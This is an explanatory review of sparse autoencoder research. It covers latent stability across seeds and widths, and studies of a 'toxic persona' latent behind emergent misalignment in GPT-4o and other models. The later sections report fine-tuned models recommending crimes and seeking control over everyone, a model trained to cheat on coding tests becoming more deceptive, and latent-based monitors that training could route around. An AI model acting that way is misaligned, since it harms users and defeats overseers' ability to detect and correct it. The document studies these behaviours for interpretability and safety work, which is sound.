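### The same data with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in the middle of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. They then paired the latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7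 (an angle of about 46 degrees or less).

SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even when nine SAEs were trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A high label score therefore doesn't show that a latent would return in another run.

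Wider SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents across training runs, as did TopK SAEs with a larger $k$. Longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so overlap between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared start.

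### How often each latent returns

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured stability for each latent separately, using 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. A latent returned in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent returned in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most latents returned either nearly always or almost never, in proportions that depended on the SAE's design:

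| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Return in at least 95% of runs | Return in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The 75 per cent average is much higher than the 42 per cent Paulo and Belrose found, but they also required the encoder directions to match and studied wider SAEs on an MLP. One-to-one pairing explains little of the difference, since it gave nearly the same matches on GPT-2.

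The unstable latents, those that returned in at most 5 per cent of runs, fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9 per cent of unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of stable ones, and mentioned phrases for 4.1 per cent of unstable latents and 32.0 per cent of stable ones. Removing stable latents also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The stable latents seem more likely to represent high-level concepts, so latents for these concepts are probably more likely to return when the dictionary is retrained.

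The unstable latents rarely return individually, but the subspace they span does. An experiment on artificial data shows how this can happen. The data had 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 whose directions lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the directions they found in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time, because a few latents can divide up a plane in many ways. A latent that doesn't return may therefore still lie in a subspace that the model uses.

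### Stitching a small SAE to a large one

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Retraining with other seeds tests uniqueness. They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

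Stitching tests whether a smaller sparse autoencoder (SAE) is complete by adding a latent from a larger SAE to it and recomputing the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the combined SAE is probably representing the same thing twice.

Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new in this sense. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smallest SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3 to it. The smallest SAE's squared error is 2.70 on inputs that don't activate this latent and 3.29 on inputs that do. In the SAE that has the latent, the error rises less, from 2.23 to 2.52.

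### Taking the Einstein latent apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if they combined them. Sparsity rewards this, because one latent does the work of two, as with the colour-and-shape latents that Lewis Smith imagined. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, a second SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of the first. It approximates each direction $d$ as

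$$d \approx c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2 + \dots,$$

where the $m_j$ are the meta-SAE's own decoder directions. The team gave it 49,152 directions to reconstruct from 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. To check whether such lists are informative, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, so the latents of a large SAE seem to be built partly from those of a small one.

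The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, so the lists leave out a good deal. The capital E is what one would expect from absorption. A latent with a composite direction can still be a good detector, because its threshold can be set so that it fires only when several components are present together, which excludes other famous scientists. The result is evidence against treating each latent as a basic unit of the model, but it doesn't show how well the latent separates Einstein from everything else.

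### The recovery principle

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can vary in all these ways even if the model has one fixed set of features. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ active features out of $M$, and that the feature directions are spread out enough for different sparse sums to give clearly different vectors. They prove that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions would need at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs.

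The main result concerns SAEs with fewer latents than the model has features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common. The recovery principle states that an SAE with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a loss close to the best possible has a latent for every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

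where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The proof has three main steps.

1. A dictionary of the $m$ most common true directions leaves out only the rarer features, so its average squared error is at most $K\,T(m)$. A well-trained SAE cannot do much worse.
2. If feature $i$ is common compared with this error, the SAE must accurately reconstruct most combinations that contain it. To reconstruct everything that $K$ features can express, it needs $K$ latents that span nearly the same subspace.
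3. Take several combinations that have only feature $i$ in common. Their subspaces meet only along its direction, so the matching groups of latents must share a latent that points that way.

If the $i$th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features the theorem guarantees grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. An SAE with 131,072 latents is 256 times as wide as one with 512, but the theorem guarantees it only about 16 times as many features.

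Three predictions follow:

- Since $T(m)$ shrinks as $m$ grows, a feature common enough for a small SAE is common enough for every larger one. Many latents in small SAEs should therefore reappear in all larger ones.
- SAEs trained on different data should share latents for the features that are common in both datasets.
- A wide enough SAE should have latents for both a general concept and its special cases.

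The third prediction needs a separate theorem because the first proof assumes that any feature can occur without any other, and the dog feature never occurs without the animal feature. The new theorem assumes that the features' strengths vary freely, so the specific feature can be strong while the general one is weak. This rules out absorption, because an absorbed general latent fires at the general feature's strength minus part of the specific one's, which would be negative on such inputs. Absorption was possible in the spelling example because "short" always carried the S direction at full strength.

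### Widths from 512 to 131,072

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the width from 512 to 131,072 and raising $k$ in steps from 32 to 128.

In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of decoder directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in every larger SAE, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. The figures were lower at other widths. With 32,768 latents, for example, they were 48.5 and 38.9 per cent. At the larger widths, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones.

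To test the second prediction, the team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five data mixtures. Any two SAEs for the same model shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. PCA directions matched in at most 15 per cent of cases, and usually in about 1 per cent, so similarity between the datasets alone doesn't explain the SAEs' agreement.

For the third, they used labelled lists of words, cities and species. At every level of these hierarchies, the average F1 of the best single latent was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. Words beginning with "a" show the predicted loss and return of a general latent. The table gives the share of words with each two-letter beginning that the Gemini latent for "a" detected:

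| Width | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with "molecules", latents that mix several true features. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with only one latent available for these features learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and neither fires on every pet. With three, it can learn a separate latent for each feature.

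The dip disappeared when the team raised $k$ for the narrower SAEs to 128, the same as for the widest, so the cause seems to have been too small a $k$ rather than too few latents. But in five of six comparisons, raising $k$ also reduced the share of directions that persisted, for example from 72.6 to 58.7 per cent for Gemini at a width of 4,096. The theory requires the right sparsity, and it isn't clear how to find it for a real model.

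### How much the findings conflict

Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with other seeds:

| Width | Latents with a match in the other run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54% |

The share of latents that match falls as the SAEs get wider, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but the number that match grows. At 32,768 latents, 54 per cent match, which isn't far from the 42 per cent Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia with a stricter matching rule. Much of the disagreement is over which trend matters. Paulo and Belrose infer from the falling share that SAEs diverge as they grow, while Peng and colleagues see promise in the growing number. Both trends make sense if SAEs agree on common features and differ on rare ones.

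Leask and colleagues' evidence of incompleteness is also consistent with the theory. The recovery principle predicts that a larger SAE will contain both new latents and latents found in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues counted the new latents, and Peng and colleagues counted the latents in a smaller SAE that reappeared in larger ones.

Leask and colleagues expect widening an SAE to produce more composite latents, whereas Peng and colleagues expect composites to break up if $k$ is also large enough. The GPT-2 SAEs don't settle this, because their L0 stayed between 42 and 44 from 3,072 latents upwards. The Einstein latent may be a composite because the SAE was too sparse. In the Gemini SAEs, latents for different beginnings with "a" had a median similarity of 0.144 at a width of 32,768 and 0.008 at 131,072, as expected if they had stopped sharing a component. However, Peng and colleagues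 used the widest SAE's latents as stand-ins for the true features, so they cannot say whether those latents would break up further. Training a meta-SAE on those latents would be a useful test.

The choice of model may also matter, since training embedding models might favour clean, stable features. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next step. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) already provides some evidence from a chemistry model, on which it compared SAEs of two widths. In layer 1, over 80 per cent of the smaller SAE's latents had a match in the SAE twice as wide, even with a matching threshold of 0.9. In layers 3 to 5, only 55 to 65 per cent did.

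### Adding an adjective

Latents can also be unstable within a single SAE, switching off when the meaning changes slightly. Bolik and colleagues, who also ran the yellow shovel test, built 200 series of phrases by putting up to five compatible adjectives before a noun. They compared the latents active on the noun itself, mostly in Gemma 3 models. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the latents active for the bare noun switched off, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

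Applying the same SAE to earlier layers showed that about 60 per cent of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier in the model's computation. On the noun, about 80 per cent of these latents now had pre-activations near zero, and few were strongly negative. Most had faded below the threshold, so the model had apparently not pushed the activation in the opposite direction.

A latent for the whole phrase could absorb the noun's latents and switch them off, but Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed similar losses. Bolik and colleagues also consider interference between overlapping directions too weak to explain the pattern. Whatever the cause, a latent labelled from a noun on its own may miss many phrases containing that noun. The study doesn't test whether a linear probe for the noun would miss them too.

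### More training data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how much data an SAE needs before its latents settle. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's matching rule. These are the shares of shared latents for Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
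|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, and their best single latents classified labelled concepts about as accurately in most set-ups. The BatchTopK SAE did this even though it shared hardly any latents with the reference. Two SAEs can therefore separate the same concepts about equally well using different directions.

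The comparison measures closeness to one particular SAE, and Ghosh and colleagues do not report how well a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens from another seed would match it. The figures may also overstate stability, because the SAEs may have started from the same weights. Two of the three matched pairs they give as examples have the same index number in both SAEs, which would otherwise be very unlikely. More data probably won't remove the problem entirely. In the GPT-2 experiments with many seeds, the share of latents that almost never returned fell early in training but levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens.

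## The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o: from separating a concept to causing behaviour

A latent can detect a concept reliably, and reappear whenever the SAE is retrained, without affecting what the model does. As with a probe, only changing the activation vector can show whether later layers use the information. The best-known tests of this kind on an abstract concept involve a latent in GPT-4o that seems to represent a toxic character and can make the model recommend crimes.

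### What each intervention measures

Suppose a latent with decoder direction $d$ has activation $z$ on some token. Suppose also that a small change $\Delta x$ in the model's activation vector changes some output score, such as the model's preference for a harmful answer, by $r \cdot \Delta x$. The vector $r$ describes how the later layers convert changes in the activation vector into changes in the score.

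| Intervention | New activation vector | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the latent | $x - z\,d$ | $-z\,(r \cdot d)$ |
| Clamping it to a value $c$ | $x + (c - z)\,d$ | $(c - z)\,(r \cdot d)$ |
| Adding its decoder direction | $x + \alpha\,d$ | $\alpha\,(r \cdot d)$ |

If later layers don't use the latent, $r \cdot d$ is zero and none of the interventions has any effect, however well the latent separates its concept. If $r \cdot d$ is 0.5 and the latent is inactive, ablating it changes nothing, but adding $6d$ raises the score by 3. Ablation therefore tests whether the latent influences the output on this token, while adding the direction tests whether it can. Clamping a latent far above its usual range, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, is much like adding its direction.

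Ablation can also give misleading results because some models have backup components that take over when another part fails. Removing a latent may therefore do little even if the model normally relies on it. Many researchers instead remove everything along a direction, replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot d)\,d$, where $d$ is a unit vector along that direction. This also deletes whatever other latents contribute along $d$, so the result is weaker evidence about the latent itself.

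Many active latents contribute little to a given answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, recorded which latents were active when five open models answered questions directly and when they wrote out their reasoning first. Ablating the latents active in both cases lowered the probability of the direct answer almost as much as ablating the same number of the most strongly active latents. Ablating as many random latents active only in the direct answer had almost no effect. The similarity of the activations in the two cases only weakly predicted the size of the effect, as a match above the median made an above-median effect only 8 per cent more likely than usual.

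### From bad advice to a toxic persona

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o further on insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to look for the cause (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. They generated 6,000 requests in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of incorrect answer caused broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

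The team used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents and a $k$ of 64. They had trained it on the middle layer of the base model, before OpenAI turned that model into a chatbot. They expected the important concepts to form at that early stage. To find the relevant latents, they

1. ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen;
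2. added the decoder direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to every token in the original GPT-4o;
3. took the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and looked for the greatest strength at which no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent;
4. kept the ten latents with the largest effects and examined the texts that activated them.

The team calls the latent with the largest effect the "toxic persona" latent, or latent #10, after its place in the original ranking. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime pilots laughing about shelling houses. In conversations with chatbots, it fires on offensive passages and jailbreaks. The output tokens closest to its decoder direction include "killing" and "executions". Several of the other nine latents represent kinds of sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

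### What the latent separates

Latent #10 separates one abstract category of text well. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless instructions, and had a language model judge which prompts told the chatbot to adopt a transgressive character. The latent's highest activation in a prompt distinguished these "persona jailbreaks" from harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. The second comparison is more informative, because the harmless instructions came from a different dataset and may differ from the jailbreaks in many irrelevant ways.

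The result applies to whole prompts. Within a passage, the latent often fires most strongly on tokens with no obvious connection to toxicity. It seems to track what sort of character is speaking, so a test on single words would miss what it represents.

The team also classified models by the change in the latent's average activation, which perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their main comparison. They expected activation to rise in the nine models used for the ranking, because they had selected latents for that rise. But the selection did not guarantee that activation would also rise after training on subtly incorrect advice, or that it would rise less after training on correct advice.

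The latent was already clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the training answers were incorrect, although the model gave no misaligned answers on the 44 prompts. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code in the training data was bad. The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which scored zero for misalignment but was more deceptive in other tests. Anyone using the latent to detect misalignment would have to decide whether to treat such cases as early warnings or false alarms.

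Fine-tuning on answers written by people sometimes produced misaligned responses without activating the latent much. The team thinks this was a different effect, because those models also became incoherent and training on good human answers was nearly as harmful as training on bad ones.

### Steering towards and away from the persona

Adding the latent's direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When asked for one wish, it chose unlimited control over everybody's life. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

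The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and brought the rate in misaligned models almost back to its original level.

However, the toxic persona latent does not account for all of the fine-tuned models' bad behaviour. Adding its direction led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas adding the direction of a satire latent did produce factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of bad behaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

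### Does the model normally use the latent?

Steering can show that a direction is sufficient to change behaviour, but bad training might work by a different mechanism. Wang and colleagues' main reply to this objection is that subtracting the direction from misaligned models suppresses their misaligned behaviour.

This answer is weaker than it appears, because subtracting a fixed vector from every token changes the score by $-\alpha\,(r \cdot d)$ whether or not the latent was active. Explaining what fine-tuning did requires multiplying $r \cdot d$ by $\Delta z$, the latent's natural rise. The ranking shows that $\Delta z$ is positive, and steering shows that $r \cdot d$ is not zero. Together, these results are good evidence that the latent contributes to the misalignment. But they don't show what share of it is due to the latent, because the team chose steering strengths by how far they could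 steer the model before it became incoherent, not by how much the latent had risen. OpenAI concedes that adding one vector can feel like a "blunt instrument" compared with the subtler changes that fine-tuning makes.

In another experiment that addresses the objection, the team steered the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. So training on incorrect advice directly rewards activating the latent, even if nothing else in the model changes. This explains why training would use the latent, though it could also use other directions.

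OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the latents whose activation had fallen most. The latent with the largest fall is most active on the marker that opens each of the chatbot's replies, and seems to represent the helpful assistant. Adding its direction brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models. Good behaviour can therefore be restored without directly changing the toxic persona latent, so success at suppressing misalignment does not identify a unique cause. However, many of the latents that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original model misbehave when subtracted, whereas the toxic persona latent could both cause misbehaviour and suppress it.

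Researchers can also find an effective direction without an SAE. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* subtracted a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. Adding the difference produced up to 50 per cent misaligned answers. Wang and colleagues report that removing this direction made many different misaligned models more aligned, which is closer to a test of what the models use. AxBench also found that such differences steer better than latents. OpenAI's team says, however, that the SAE helped them make progress faster by supplying a list of hypotheses to test.

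Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied a persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B. Transplanting it into a model that shared only its early training with the source model made 2.83 per cent of answers misaligned, so the direction can cause the behaviour. But whether fine-tuning used the direction depended on the training method. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices.

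### Holding the latents down during fine-tuning

If misalignment depended on a few latents, preventing them from changing during fine-tuning should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly with bad financial advice. From an SAE with about 131,000 latents at layer 20 of 32, they chose 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

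$$\lambda \left[ \sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\; z_k^{\text{base}} - z_k)^2 \right].$$

Here $z_k$ is a latent's activation in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the latents whose activation rises with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those whose activation falls. The penalty applies only when a latent's activation moves in the harmful direction.

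The task is hard because the model still has to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious elsewhere. Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers to 29 held-out prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty ($\lambda = 1{,}000$) lowered this to 21 per cent with hardly any incoherence. A very strong penalty ($\lambda = 100{,}000$) lowered it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers above the SAE gave a better trade-off, cutting misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent with little added incoherence.

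Penalising the 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the team fine-tuned on other kinds of bad data. With $\lambda = 13{,}000$, the average reduction over six areas was 93 per cent. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models were 4.14 per cent less likely to give the bad advice they had been trained to give. This was a better trade-off than four alternatives achieved, including a penalty on any departure from the original model's outputs.

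Penalising 20 random latents had no effect, so the choice of latents mattered. Misalignment fell sharply only when the penalty covered about 13 latents. Penalising only the three added between 10 and 13 did little, so the sharp fall came from the group as a whole.

These results come from one pass through the training data. With further training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. After two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned, although the penalty term had stayed near zero. That term is computed only on the answers in the training data, so a near-zero value doesn't prove that the 20 latents were also suppressed on the test prompts.

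Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations for why misalignment returned. The latents might have changed meaning, but the pair think this unlikely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. Good reconstruction is weak evidence, since partly random dictionaries can also achieve it. Later layers might have learned to bypass the block, but misalignment also returned when the team froze those layers. They favour the third explanation, that the model had begun to use other directions at or before layer 20.

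To test this, they replaced the layer 20 activation with the original model's activation for each token the model generated. Misalignment fell to zero and the answers stayed coherent. This places the problem at or before layer 20, but it doesn't show which directions are responsible, because the whole vector was replaced. A new search found 20 more latents in the same layer that could still steer the model, with about 60 per cent of the effect of the original ones. Blocking both groups kept misalignment consistently lower, but the combined set had 100 latents, and larger sets generally worked better anyway.

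A minor latent can cause misalignment when a penalty holds the main one fixed. Suppose misalignment depends on $2a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two latents. Gradient descent changes $a$ twice as fast as $b$, so a step that raises $b$ by 1 raises the total by 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. If a penalty holds $a$ fixed, the same step raises the total by only 1. The misbehaviour then takes five times as long to appear, and it comes from $b$, which had seemed unimportant.

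The return of misalignment is strong evidence against one latent being the only route from the concept to the behaviour. In Llama, even 20 latents did not cover every route. This result is not evidence against linear directions, since the replacement latents are directions too, and a latent can still detect toxic characters in a text. But it matters for monitoring, because a latent that reliably indicates misalignment after ordinary fine-tuning could fail to do so after training that penalises that latent.

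### A yardstick from sentences about Mary and John

The toxic persona experiments cannot show how well an ideal dictionary would have done, because nobody has a full list of the variables behind misalignment. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, chose a task for which earlier research had identified the relevant variables. GPT-2 small reads an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went shopping, John gave a book to", and has to supply the name that has appeared only once, in this case Mary. The model keeps track of the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two came first.

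The team used these labels to build a supervised dictionary. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{answer is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[x].$$

To change the answer from John to Mary, they subtracted $u_{\text{John}}$ and added $u_{\text{Mary}}$. The edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a sentence in which the name really was Mary. They edited the inputs and outputs of attention heads, which move information between tokens. The supervised edits worked well.

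For a fair comparison, an SAE could also make only two changes, typically removing one latent and adding another. The team chose either the latents that brought the activation closest to its target or those with the highest F1 for the names involved. Only selection by F1 tests whether a latent's meaning predicts its effect. The team also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with one latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by overwriting everything, without having separated the variables.

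ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs came close, especially when the team chose latents without regard to their meaning. An earlier version by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had found that SAEs fell short, and the results from newer designs changed that conclusion. An SAE with a frozen random decoder did significantly worse, which is consistent with the causal editing results for frozen decoders on Gemma.

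The good scores came under favourable conditions, because the team had trained those SAEs only on sentences from the task and the TopK ones had three active latents, one for each variable. ReLU SAEs trained on general text did even worse than those trained on the task. The team also tested a small model trained on children's stories, using TopK SAEs trained on the model's general training data. Changing up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors.

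SAEs can also miss a variable that the model uses. In one attention head, removing the name to predict affects the output about as much as removing the repeated name. Yet the SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85 per cent of the names to predict, and for no more than 10 per cent of the repeated names. The vectors for the repeated names are slightly shorter. When the team artificially weakened the signal for the names to predict, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated names, so a small difference in strength can leave a variable without latents of its own.
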